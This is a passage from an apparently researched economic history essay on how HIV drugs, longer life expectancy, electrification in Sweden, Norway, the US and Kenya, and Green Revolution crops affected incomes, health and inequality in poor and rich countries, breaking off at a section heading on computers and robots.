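New HIV drugs took much longer than necessary to reach the people who needed them most. In 1996 doctors began combining three antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, and deaths from AIDS in rich countries fell quickly. But a year's treatment cost more than $10,000. In 2002 HIV killed about 2.14 million people in low-income countries and about 20,000 in high-income ones.

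Many campaigners blamed drug patents for the delay. Others replied that patents hardly mattered, because many poor countries failed to deliver even cheap medicines whose patents had expired. Cutler and colleagues reported this argument in 2006. At that time, the drugs were still not generally available even in South Africa, by far the richest country in its region.

Events since then suggest that price and funding were the larger obstacles. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, and competition later brought the price of standard treatment below $50. The American government's PEPFAR programme and the Global Fund, an international health fund, paid for much of the treatment. UNAIDS, the United Nations' HIV programme, estimates that 77% of the 40.8 million people living with HIV received treatment in 2024. Annual AIDS-related deaths fell from 2.1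 million in 2004 to 630,000 in 2024.

Dependence on donors also made these gains fragile. In January 2025 the American government froze most foreign aid, which interrupted HIV services in many countries. In July, UNAIDS warned that a permanent loss of American HIV funding could cause 4 million additional deaths by 2029.

Lenacapavir, a new drug that protects against HIV with two injections a year, has reached poor countries much sooner. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. The United States approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Its US list price was $28,218 a year.

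In September 2025 two Indian manufacturers agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year from 2027, one seven-hundredth of the American list price. They are allowed to sell the drug in 120 mostly poor countries. Brazil, which took part in the trials, is not included, so some middle-income countries could wait longer than poorer ones. The first shipments were small, and donors initially planned to supply only 2 million people over three years.

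### Did longer lives raise incomes?

Better health could make a country richer because healthier people can work and learn more. But when fewer children die, the population also grows, so more people share the same land and capital. Acemoglu and Johnson tried to measure the overall effect in *Disease and Development* (2007), using the rapid spread of new medicines and public health measures from the 1940s.

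Economic growth may itself improve health, so simply comparing the two across countries could mislead. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used an instrumental variable, based on how many people in each country had died of particular diseases before new ways of controlling them became available worldwide. A country with many deaths from malaria and tuberculosis stood to gain more from insecticides and antibiotics than one with few, regardless of its later economic policies. This measure predicted changes in life expectancy after 1940 but not before.

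Acemoglu and Johnson found that a 1% increase in life expectancy raised population by 1.7 to 2% but had a much smaller effect on total output. If a 10% rise in life expectancy increased population by 18% and output by 10%, for example, income per person would fall by about 7% (1.10 ÷ 1.18 = 0.93). They found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per person.

Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014) replied in *Disease and Development Revisited* that this conclusion depends on assuming that a country's health and income in 1940 had no effect on its later growth. The countries with the worst health in 1940 gained the most years of life. For example, life expectancy might rise from 60 to 70 in one country and from 40 to 60 in another. If healthy children become productive workers decades later, the first country may grow faster because its children were already healthy in 1940. Researchers who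 ignored this delay would wrongly attribute the second country's slower growth to its larger gain in life expectancy.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) responded with data going back to 1900, which let them allow for such delayed effects, and still found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per person. The criticism makes their original estimate less certain, but it does not show that longer lives raised income. A country's gain in health is so closely related to its poor health at the start that their effects are hard to separate.

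The effect probably also depends on how quickly birth rates fall. In Sweden, Ager and colleagues found that the birth rate fell as vaccination saved more infants, so the number of surviving children and population growth did not change. In many poor countries after the Second World War, birth rates fell only slowly, and the population grew very fast. The individual gains that Bhalotra and colleagues found in the United States could occur in either case, since a healthier worker can earn more than others even if a larger population lowers average earnings.

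Acemoglu and Johnson's argument may also explain why countries with faster economic growth between 1960 and 2000 did not generally have larger gains in life expectancy. Growth may have improved health while better health slowed growth in income per person, so that the two effects nearly cancelled out. Cutler and colleagues instead emphasize public action. China achieved most of its post-war fall in infant mortality before its rapid economic growth began around 1980, and India's progress slowed after its economic growth accelerated in the 1990s.

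Income per person also leaves out the value of longer lives. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the increase in American life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth about as much as all the growth in other goods and services. By that standard, a poor country where people gained twenty years of life became much better off even if average income did not grow.

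## Electricity in factories, homes and villages

Electricity reached factories, city homes, farms and poor villages at very different times. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but nine in ten American farms still had no electricity in 1930, and most rural Kenyans still had none in 2000. How much poor people gained depended largely on whether electricity brought new jobs to the area or only lit their homes.

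### Forty years in the factory

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper on the electric dynamo is still the standard explanation of the slow adoption.

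In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. History News Network describes factories stacked on many floors around the engine, with all the drive belts running at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

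The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-storey building that did not have to support heavy shafts. One machine could stop without the others, and only the machines that were running used power. But the change usually required a new building, and an owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to pull it down.

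By about 1920, electric motors supplied roughly half of the power in American factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster after the First World War. They attribute this to the redesign of factories around electric power, which saved fixed capital as well as labour. David had earlier estimated that growth in electric motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration.

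In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues dispute the idea that electricity took a long time to raise productivity. Using data from 1890 to 1940, they compared industries that needed a lot of energy with those that needed little, in American counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Labour productivity rose soon after electricity arrived, and the gains lasted. Factories also quickly invested in more equipment and reorganised their work.

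These findings conflict less than they seem to, because David counts the years from the first generating stations, while Fiszbein and colleagues measure what happened once a place had power. If electricity makes a factory 30% more productive within two years, but only 5% of factories have it, national productivity rises by 1.5%. Much of the national delay may therefore have come from the slow spread of electricity to factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, is consistent with this, linking delays in adoption to the need for better transmission lines and better access to finance.

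Factories could adopt electricity quickly where water power was cheap. In Norway, electricity's share of the energy used in manufacturing rose from 6% in 1905 to 80% in 1920.

### Earnings along Sweden's Western Line

Sweden had powerful waterfalls but little coal, and most of its factories were far from the falls. In 1893 the company ASEA sent electricity 15 kilometres from a hydroelectric plant to the iron mines at Grängesberg, which proved that long-distance transmission was possible there. The state utility Vattenfall then built the Western Line, completed in 1921, to join its power stations at Trollhättan in the south-west and Älvkarleby on the east coast. Parishes between the two stations got early access to electricity largely because of their location.

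Jayes, Molinder and Enflo (2025), in *Power for progress*, used the line to estimate how electricity affected individual earnings. They compared people born in parishes along it with people born in nearby parishes that it did not pass through. The 1930 census recorded incomes and schooling as well as occupations. An early poster on the project, Jayes's *How does getting access to new technology (electricity) impact your returns*, gives a sample of 343,000 people and the following model, here simplified:

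outcome = constant + β × (born in a parish on the line) + age, occupational class and other characteristics

When the outcome is income, β is the difference in income between otherwise similar people from the two groups of parishes. Jayes and colleagues used the parish of birth because ambitious workers may have moved to places with electricity. Counting these workers as beneficiaries would attribute to electricity the income they earned through ambition.

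By 1930 people born along the line earned about 30 to 45% more than the comparison group, according to the study's summary in the doctoral thesis *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025). People with low incomes and those with only primary education gained the most, so inequality fell within these parishes. The study found no increase in unemployment. Fewer people worked as farm labourers, and more had factory jobs, jobs connected with electricity, or farms of their own.

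The poorest probably gained most because electricity created work that people with basic schooling could do. Factories near the line wanted more workers, so farmers probably had to pay more to keep theirs. Consistent with this, most of the rise in income came from higher earnings within broad occupational groups rather than from people moving between them. The engineers who built and ran the new systems came from all over the country. Those in electrical and mechanical fields moved an average of about 350 kilometres for work, so local employers did not have to raise pay to compete for a few local experts.

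Electric motors also replaced farm labour. In the 1920s Swedish farmers used them mainly for threshing. The loss of this winter work had set off riots in England a century earlier, but Swedish labourers apparently had better alternatives. In an earlier study of Swedish electrification, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo found that strikes became more common after electricity arrived, but that workers were mostly demanding better terms rather than defending threatened jobs. Workers who expect a machine to replace them seldom have the bargaining power to demand better terms.

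The gains were similar whether local unions were strong or weak, and Jayes and colleagues conclude that electricity itself favoured workers. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because comparing neighbouring parishes cannot measure the influence of national unions, laws and schools, which affected both groups of parishes.

The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Only about 30% of parishes in the 1930 census had been digitised, though the digitised ones had similar occupations before the line arrived. The census recorded incomes only above a tax threshold, so the figures for the lowest earners are incomplete. Some of the measured gain may be work that moved from the comparison parishes to parishes along the line.

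Besides electricity, structural change in the economy played a large role in making Swedish incomes more equal, according to *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* (2026), which uses about 232,000 individual tax returns. The paper notes that much of the levelling in the twentieth century came before progressive taxes and the welfare state, and that incomes levelled as much in neutral Sweden as in countries that had fought in the world wars.

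In the VoxEU column *Electrifying equality* (2024), Jayes and colleagues write that optimists and pessimists about artificial intelligence both expect it to increase inequality, whereas electricity reduced inequality in Sweden. An earlier working-paper version of *Power for progress* concludes that economists should pay more attention to the features of each technology. Jayes is more cautious in the thesis, noting that Sweden had unusual institutions and that the state was involved in electrification from early on.

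Another part of the thesis, on 71 large Swedish companies, suggests that managers' priorities also matter. After a company appointed its first board member with engineering experience in the United States, its workforce tended to grow if the appointment came before 1945 and to shrink if it came later. Companies did not choose board members at random, so other changes at these companies could explain part of the difference.

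### Better jobs in Norway, fewer middling ones in America

A similar test comes from Norway, where companies and municipalities built more than 140 hydroelectric plants between 1890 and 1920, mostly in the countryside. Electricity could not yet travel far, so factories had to open near the waterfalls. *Who Benefited from Industrialization* (Leknes and Modalsli, 2020) compared municipalities with and without plants and followed individual workers from the 1900 census to the 1910 census.

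After a plant opened in a municipality, the share of workers in manufacturing rose by about 2.7 percentage points and the share in farming, fishing and forestry fell by 4.1. Unskilled workers there were 5 percentage points more likely to move into skilled manual or white-collar work within the decade. Sons of unskilled workers were 11 percentage points more likely to have a better occupation than their fathers.

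Investors might have built plants in places that were already advancing, so Leknes and Modalsli also used the slope and flow of local rivers as an instrumental variable. This raised the estimate for unskilled workers to 14 points, but with a wide margin of error. When they classified workers by where they lived in 1910 instead of 1900, the estimate without this instrument rose from 5 to 18 points, because it included people who had moved to the new industrial towns and would often have done well anywhere. The Swedish study used birthplaces to avoid this problem.

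Leknes and Modalsli call hydropower "skill biased", meaning that it raised demand for skilled workers. Jayes presents Swedish electrification as evidence against that idea. The two results are more similar than they first appear. In Norway, people who could read and write but had little formal training moved into skilled jobs, and probably learned much of the work on the job. In Sweden, people with only primary education had the largest gains in income. The Norwegian census did not record earnings, so it is less clear how much the new jobs paid.

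In the United States, factory electrification seems to have been worse for workers in the middle of the skill range than for those above or below them. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, studied the tasks involved in American occupations in the decades before the Second World War. Electrification raised the demand for clerical work, calculation, planning and dealing with people, relative to manual work. It lowered the relative demand for jobs requiring dexterity, which were mostly mid-skilled. Economists call this pattern *hollowing out*.

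Leknes and Modalsli looked for the same pattern by sorting rural workers into five groups by the typical pay and education of their occupation. The last column shows the difference between municipalities that gained a hydroelectric plant and those that did not, after adjusting for other local characteristics.

| Skill group | Share of workers, 1900 | Average change by 1910 (percentage points) | Extra change with a hydroelectric plant |
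|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20.6% | −9.4 | +4.1 |
| Low | 55.9% | +13.4 | −6.5 |
| Medium | 12.0% | −3.4 | +1.0 |
| High | 1.7% | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Highest | 9.9% | −0.3 | +2.3 |

The lowest and highest groups grew relative to the others where plants opened, which looks like a hollowing out of the middle. But one of those other groups, the "low" group, includes farmers, so its relative decline may largely reflect the move out of farming. The pattern is less clear among manual workers alone, and Leknes and Modalsli find no decisive evidence that any group was systematically left behind.

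Differences in the work people did before electrification probably explain much of the contrast with America. Gray studied manufacturing, where many people already had skilled manual jobs to lose. In rural Scandinavia, the usual alternative to a factory job was farm labour. Leknes and Modalsli cite an American study by Gaggl, Gray and Morin, which also found that electricity drew workers from farms into factories and that those workers moved up the earnings distribution.

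The North Carolina study found that average wages rose in factories that adopted electricity, but the skill premium also grew and labour's share of income fell.

### Lines to American farms

City homes got electricity decades before farms did. The table gives the percentage of American homes with electric service in official statistics.

| Year | Farms | Other homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2% | 47% |
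| 1930 | 10% | 85% |
| 1940 | 33% | 91% |
| 1950 | 78% | 97% |

Norwegian households were ahead of American ones. Only one in ten had electric lighting in 1900, but two-thirds did by 1920.

Private power companies avoided American farms because a mile of line might serve only two or three customers. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines and also lent money for wiring houses. The economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found that these loans improved farm productivity in the 1930s.

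However, public lending favoured better-off districts, because officials approved a cooperative's application partly on whether its members could repay. Tenant farmers also usually needed their landlord's permission to wire the house, much as Parisian tenants had depended on landlords for sewer connections.

Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini studied American counties as the electric grid expanded between 1930 and 1960. Electricity raised the value of farmland almost immediately, because it made farms more productive and farmhouses more comfortable. An average farm gained roughly $50,000 in value, in 1990 prices, while a mile of line cost $7,200 to $16,000. Even at the higher cost, a line would have been worth building for one farm every three miles.

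In the short run, local wages did not rise and industries other than farming did not grow, so landowners received most of the financial gain. Tenants and labourers could benefit from better housing, though tenants may have paid for it in higher rent. But counties that got electricity early were still growing faster than others decades after the whole country had it, with higher incomes and property values and more activity outside farming.

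In a separate study of the same three decades, Lewis found that infant mortality also fell as rural homes gained access to electricity. An electric pump could supply running water to a house miles from the nearest waterworks, a refrigerator kept milk from spoiling, and electric stoves replaced smoky wood and coal fires. These benefits required appliances as well as a connection, so a family that could afford only light bulbs presumably gained less.

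### The smoke from power stations

Much of this electricity came from burning coal, which had already harmed health in English industrial towns. Clay, Lewis and Severnini studied coal-fired power plants in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, when most had little equipment to clean their smoke. They compared how infant mortality changed near the plants and farther away as generation expanded.

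The effect of coal-fired generation on infant deaths depended on how many local homes already had electricity. Where most did, more generation meant more deaths, because families breathed the smoke but gained little from the extra power. Where few did, the benefits of new connections offset some or all of the harm. A study of only newly connected homes would miss deaths among people living near the power station, who often did not receive the new supply.

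Scandinavian hydropower avoided this problem, so the Swedish and Norwegian results are a poor guide to electricity's total effect on welfare in places that generated it from coal.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Villages in poor countries have gained electricity mostly since 2000. Between then and 2022, the share of rural people with access rose from 17% to 99% in Bangladesh, from 49% to nearly 100% in India, and from 7% to 66% in Kenya, according to Chen. Yet Chen notes that, in recent studies, connecting households to the grid has brought only modest or negligible economic gains.

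The best-known of these studies is a trial by the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram in 150 rural communities in western Kenya. They chose homes close enough to an existing transformer to get a connection, which normally cost about $400. In half of the communities, selected at random, they offered free or discounted connections. Because the selection was random, any later difference between the groups was unlikely to come from differences in wealth or ambition at the start.

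Demand fell steeply as the price rose. Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but only about 23% paid $171 and about 6% paid $284. From these choices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a connection was worth about $150 to the average household. Each connection cost about $650 to supply, even when the whole community connected at once, which spread the cost of the poles and wires. The $150 estimate is probably too low, because a family without savings or credit may be unable to pay what electricity is worth to it. Frequent power cuts and slow service also made a connection less attractive.

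Over roughly the next two and a half years, the newly connected households used very little electricity. The trial found no meaningful improvement in their incomes, health or children's education.

The Kenyan trial is much better evidence of what a household connection does for a poor family within a few years than any of the historical studies. It doesn't contradict the Scandinavian results, though, because Swedish and Norwegian workers gained mainly from new employers, whether or not they had electric light at home. The trial connected houses but did not bring factories to villages where few people had the money to start a business or buy an electric machine.

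The length of time each study covered may also explain part of the difference. The Swedish census measured incomes nine years after the Western Line was completed, and American farm counties diversified over decades. Effects on schooling could take just as long to appear in earnings. The historical estimates may also be too high, because none of those studies could assign power lines at random.

Other evidence from poor countries is more encouraging. Taryn Dinkelman studied the extension of the grid to rural South Africa after apartheid. She used flat land as an instrumental variable because lines cost less to build there. Women's employment rose by about 9 percentage points within five years. Many households switched from wood to electric cooking, which gave women more time for paid work. In *Energy and rural households well-being*, a review of recent research, Tritah and Saurel also find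 that much of the benefit comes through women's position in the household and the community. They conclude that local development requires both access to electricity and other policies suited to rural households.

In 2015 Kenya cut the price of a connection for many rural homes to about $171 and let families pay in instalments, with development banks lending the government much of the money. But as Chen points out, poor households also need reliable power that they can afford to use. In the trial, most families who received a free connection still could not afford the appliances that had made electricity so useful on American farms.

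## High-yielding crops in poor countries

In the 1960s plant breeders developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain than traditional ones when given enough water and fertiliser. Their spread through Asia and Latin America, and the later spread of improved varieties of other crops, became known as the *Green Revolution*. The seeds reached poor villages much sooner than electricity did. New varieties covered about 40% of Asia's cereal land by 1980 and about 80% by 2000. Harvests grew, but economists argued for decades about whether poor people benefited.

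### Short plants, water and fertiliser

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and heavy doses of fertiliser tend to make them topple over. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender explain in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) that semi-dwarf varieties have shorter, stiffer stalks that can hold up more grain. They also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves. Some new rice varieties also matured faster, so farmers with irrigation could grow an extra crop each year.

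The American breeder Norman Borlaug crossed Japanese semi-dwarf wheat with Mexican varieties and brought seeds to India in 1963. In 1965 India released two semi-dwarf varieties from his Mexican programme. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its first semi-dwarf rice, IR8, in 1966. India's national rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute averaged over 2,500 a year in its early years. American foundations and aid agencies paid for much of this research, partly because they feared hunger would lead to communist revolutions.

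The research centres gave their varieties away, and farmers could save seed from the harvest and share or sell it. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1977–78 that area had doubled and made up about two-thirds of the four countries' wheat land.

Water and fertiliser were harder to get than seed. About a quarter of Asia's farmland was already irrigated by 1970. Governments subsidised fertiliser, power and water, expanded farm credit and tried to keep grain prices stable. Fertiliser use grew by almost 11% a year between 1967 and 1982. Asia's cereal harvest roughly doubled between 1970 and 1995, from 313 to 650 million tonnes, while its population grew by 60%.

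### Large farmers and small ones

Critics soon argued that the new crops made large farmers richer and harmed tenants and labourers. The economist Keith Griffin made an influential version of this case in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974). Large landowners could borrow cheaply and had better access to water and fertiliser, so they adopted the new varieties first. Once farming became more profitable, they had reason to raise rents, or to evict tenants and farm the land themselves with tractors. Small farmers who couldn't afford the new methods would get lower prices for their crops as other farmers' harvests grew.

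Small farmers were at a disadvantage partly because they could buy seed in small amounts, but not wells or tractors. *Beer, barley, livestock, milk*, a study of farming in Rajasthan, cites an estimate that high-yielding wheat needed at least 15 acres to be viable, even in ideal conditions. It concludes from earlier research that small farmers and women missed many of the benefits, and that wealthier upper-caste farmers gained disproportionately.

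*The Green Revolution* (Hayami and Ruttan, 1984) defended the new varieties. Asia's rural population was growing quickly, which would have made land scarcer and labour cheaper even without them. Hayami and Ruttan argued that countries could not achieve both growth and equity without crops productive enough to offset this pressure. Ruttan also complained that critics often confused the effects of seeds with those of machines. Higher yields usually require more work at harvest, whereas a tractor replaces workers, and a farmer can adopt either without the other. But Hayami and Ruttan accepted that seeds alone would not be enough, because rural incomes also depended on the growth of jobs outside farming.

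Later evidence on the new varieties was more favourable. Hazell and Ramasamy (1991), in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, studied rice growing in the North Arcot district of southern India. Small farmers adopted the new varieties later than large farmers, but virtually all farmers eventually did. Small farmers and landless labourers gained proportionally as much as large farmers. Both groups also consumed substantially more calories and protein after ten years, and larger rice harvests accounted for about a third of the increase in calories.

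Whether equal percentage gains increase inequality depends on how it is measured. If a landowner's income rises from 20,000 to 30,000 rupees and a labourer's from 2,000 to 3,000, both gain 50% and the Gini coefficient stays the same, but the gap between them grows from 18,000 to 27,000 rupees. A researcher visiting during the first few harvests, before small farmers adopted the new varieties, would have found a wider gap by either measure.

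Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, compared more than 300 research reports on the new crops, published in the 1970s and 1980s. About four-fifths of those that reached a conclusion found that inequality had increased. Western authors, and those who wrote general essays about several countries, were more likely to report an increase than Asian authors and those who did case studies in India or the Philippines.

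Counting reports therefore can't settle the question, especially since many essays may have relied on the same few early surveys. Case studies provide direct evidence but may describe unusually successful districts. North Arcot is good evidence that small farmers could catch up, but not that they did everywhere. Farm growth reduced poverty considerably in Punjab, where land ownership was relatively equal. In Bihar, where a few landlords held much more power, poverty fell less and growth slowed sooner.

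### Who gains when grain becomes cheaper

Large harvests lower the price of food, which helps people who buy it and hurts farmers who sell it. In this invented example, the price of rice falls from 10 to 9 rupees a kilogram. A landless family earns 5,000 rupees a year and buys 300 kilograms of rice. Two farmers each sell 1,000 kilograms at first and each have costs of 5,000 rupees. One then gets the new seeds and sells 1,500 kilograms, but his costs rise to 5,700 rupees because he needs more fertiliser.

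| Household | What is measured | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landless family | Money left after buying rice | 2,000 | 2,300 | +300 |
| Farmer without the new seeds | Income from rice | 5,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| Farmer with the new seeds | Income from rice | 5,000 | 7,800 | +2,800 |

When the price falls by 1 rupee per kilogram, the landless family gains the equivalent of 6% of its income. The farmer without the seeds loses a fifth of his income, although his harvest is as good as before. The farmer with the seeds gains because his cost per kilogram falls by 1.20 rupees, from 5.00 to 3.80, which is more than the fall in price.

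Evenson and Gollin, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, found that consumers across developing countries generally gained from cheaper food, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices. The journalist Katie Mantell reported when the results appeared that some farmers whose yields had not improved lost income. Many of these farmers lived in dry or hilly areas where the early varieties did poorly.

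A very poor farmer may be a net buyer of food, because many small farms do not grow enough to feed the family all year. Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst studied how the new varieties affected the poor as growers, workers and buyers of food. They concluded that small farmers tended to adopt the varieties after a delay, and that poor consumers gained from cheaper food, much as British workers had from cheap American grain after 1870.

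Those gains last only if poor people keep earning as much as before. If the landless family in the example normally finds 300 days of paid work a year, losing 18 of them cancels the benefit of cheaper rice. Osmani's *Growth and Entitlements* applies to this problem the economist Amartya Sen's analysis of famines, which showed that people can starve even when their country has enough food, because they have no land to grow it on and no money to buy it. Poor people's access to food therefore depends on what they can grow or buy, rather than on how much the country produces.

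*An Assessment of the Impact of Agricultural Research in South Asia* reports that the share of South Asians who were poor fell from about 59% in 1975 to about 43% by the early 1990s, and gives agricultural research some of the credit. But poverty and malnutrition persisted even after most countries in the region had plentiful national supplies of food.

### Estimating the effect from release dates

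A study of one district cannot measure what cheaper food did for city dwellers or people who left farming. Comparing countries is also difficult, because governments that supported agriculture well may also have had better schools and roads. To address this problem, Gollin and colleagues used the dates when international research centres first released high-yielding varieties of different crops.

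| Crop type | First release of a high-yielding variety | Average extra yield growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cereals | Wheat 1965, rice and maize 1966, barley 1979, millet 1982, sorghum 1983 | 1.3 percentage points a year |
| Beans and other pulses | Cowpeas 1974, dry beans 1979, lentils 1980, chickpeas 1984, groundnuts 1985 | 0.7 points a year |
| Roots and tubers | Cassava 1984, yams 1990, sweet potatoes 1999 | 0.9 points a year |

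The dates when new varieties of each crop became available depended mainly on how much breeders already knew about the crop and when the centres began work on it. They had little to do with any one country's prospects for growth. The centres made their varieties available across the developing world at almost the same time, so a government did not determine when its country could first get them.

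Gollin and colleagues first compared yields of different crops within the same country and year. If rice yields rise faster than cassava yields after 1966, good weather or better roads are unlikely to be the reason, since they would usually help both crops. The comparison also included nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had largely ignored. Before new varieties of a crop were released, its yields followed the same trend as those of the other crops. Relative to the other crops, its yields were 9% higher ten years after the release and 75% higher after forty years. The rise was gradual because farmers adopted the new varieties over many years and breeders kept improving them.

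The next step was to predict how much each country would gain from the crops it had been growing in 1961–64:

predicted gain in yields = sum over all crops of (crop's share of food output × gain in that crop's yield)

At the average rates in the table, a cereal that breeders improved in 1966 would yield 77% more by 2010, and cassava, which they improved in 1984, would yield 26% more. A country whose food output had been 80% rice and 20% cassava would gain 67% (0.8 × 77 + 0.2 × 26), and one with the opposite mix would gain 36%. Using separate estimates for each crop, Gollin and colleagues found an average gain of 44% across 90 developing countries, excluding any benefit from farmers moving land and labour to better uses.

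They then compared predicted gains with what happened to incomes. Before 1965, countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had grown about as fast as other developing countries, but from about 1975 they grew faster. The estimates imply that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have lowered average income in the developing world in 2010 by 17%, from $7,580 to $6,306. In the least developed countries, average income would have been 19% lower, at $1,659 instead of $2,051.

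Incomes rose by more than the value of the extra grain because higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children. If the crops had arrived ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010, about 4% more. Acemoglu and Johnson had found that new medicines made populations grow, but with high-yielding crops, birth rates fell more than death rates. About a fifth of the gain in income per person came from having fewer dependants per worker.

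The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The margin of error for the main income estimate runs from less than half the estimate to more than one and a half times it. Rice-growing countries such as South Korea also built up export industries after 1965, and the estimated effect of the new crops would wrongly include any extra growth that this caused. Gollin and colleagues checked that the results held when they allowed for earlier growth and the initial size of the farm sector, but that cannot rule out every later difference between countries.

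They also estimate that incomes in 2010 would have been 51% lower if the Green Revolution had never happened. They rightly treat this figure with caution, because it assumes that nobody else would have bred better crops in 45 years and that no other source of growth would have replaced them.

### Fewer infant deaths

Better harvests can save babies' lives by feeding pregnant and breastfeeding women or by raising family income. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) combined a map of where modern crop varieties had spread with survey data on more than 600,000 children in 37 developing countries. According to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, they found that the spread of these crops between 1961 and 2000 reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a starting rate of 18%, a fall of 13 to 29%. Poor households and baby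 boys benefited most.

By 2000, the reduction in infant mortality from high-yielding crops amounted to about 3 to 6 million fewer deaths a year, based on roughly 120 million births. This total cannot simply be added to the estimated 154 million lives saved by vaccines. A well-fed child is more likely to survive measles, so both estimates may count the same child.

India's infant mortality fell from 164 to 67 deaths per 1,000 births between 1960 and 2000, while its wheat yields more than tripled. Many other things changed in those years, so *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2018) used difference-in-differences to isolate the effect of high-yielding crops. It found that infant mortality fell as farmers adopted the new varieties.

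The result also held among children of the same mother. A mother's caste, schooling and family background are largely the same for a child born before the new crops arrived and one born afterwards, so they cannot explain why the younger child was more likely to survive. The benefits were larger for boys, rural children, low-caste children and children whose mothers' characteristics put them at higher risk.

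These findings are evidence against the claim that the gains stayed with large landowners, because wealthy families were too few, and their infant mortality already too low, to explain the results. Gollin and colleagues' comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. In countries where half the workforce farmed, a 10% increase in predicted yields lowered infant mortality by about 10%.

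### Fertiliser in the water, and diabetes later

The fertiliser that made the new varieties productive also polluted rivers and wells. Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon combined Indian water-quality measurements with survey data on children's health. Farmers apply fertiliser at particular times in the growing season, so early exposure in pregnancy depends partly on the month of conception. According to the International Growth Centre's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India*, exposure in the month after conception made a baby more likely to die within a month of birth and did lasting harm to the health of children who survived. The effects were largest among the most vulnerable, particularly the children of uneducated women, according to the abstract in Campbell (2014), *Seasonal Effects of Water Quality*.

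The finding that the new crops saved infants' lives holds despite this harm. Places that adopted the crops generally used more fertiliser too, so Bharadwaj and colleagues' estimate includes much of the local damage. It might not include damage from pollution that rivers carried to places that gained little from the new crops. The pollution was partly avoidable, because subsidies encouraged farmers to use more fertiliser than their crops could absorb.

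Other harm took decades to appear. *The Curse of Plenty* (Sekhri and Shastry, 2024) compared Indian districts with different amounts of groundwater. Districts with more groundwater adopted more of the new crops because farmers there could irrigate more easily. Men born in these districts after the crops arrived were more likely to develop diabetes.

The likely reason is a change in diet. Households in these districts consumed more calories, and the effect varied with local eating habits. The American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024) also links the greatest increases in farm productivity to the highest rates of diabetes among men later in life. Sekhri and Shastry suspect that mothers and young children ate much more rice, but they call their evidence on diet suggestive rather than conclusive. Some of the men with diabetes might have died in infancy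 without the larger harvests, so better survival may explain part of the increase in disease.

Cheap grain did not necessarily make a varied diet affordable. In Bangladesh, the price of rice fell between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, but the real prices of foods richer in vitamins and minerals rose. Breeders and governments had concentrated on staple crops because their first aim was to prevent famine.

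### Why much of Africa gained late

African farmers depended much more than Asian ones on cassava, sorghum, millet and other crops that breeders improved late. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international centres could start with good breeding lines. Scientists knew far less about tropical root crops. The centre in Nigeria released its first cassava variety in 1984, eighteen years after IR8 rice. Yields of sorghum and millet rose only modestly even after breeders released improved varieties.

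Asia's large irrigated plains also suited the early varieties unusually well, because a single type of rice could spread across a wide area with similar growing conditions. Much less of Africa's farmland was irrigated, and conditions varied more from place to place. Many African farmers lived far from good roads, which made fertiliser more expensive and surplus grain harder to sell.

Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that the share of sub-Saharan cropland under improved varieties rose by as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades. The economist Gordon McCord, one of von der Goltz's co-authors, told ScienceAlert that infant mortality in the region would be 31% lower if the crops had spread there as they did in South Asia. That estimate assumes African families would have benefited as much as those elsewhere, which is uncertain where farmers lack water and fertiliser.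 Von der Goltz and colleagues warned in Medical Xpress (2020) that funding for cereal breeding in sub-Saharan Africa had been falling for decades, even though the continent had the fewest modern varieties.

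## Computers and industrial robots

American pay became much more unequal after 1980, as computers spread through offices and robots through factories. The pay gap between college graduates and people with less schooling widened, and middle-wage jobs became scarcer. Economists broadly agree on these trends but disagree about how much machines contributed to them, compared with trade, weaker unions and a minimum wage that fell after inflation.

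### Routine and nonroutine tasks

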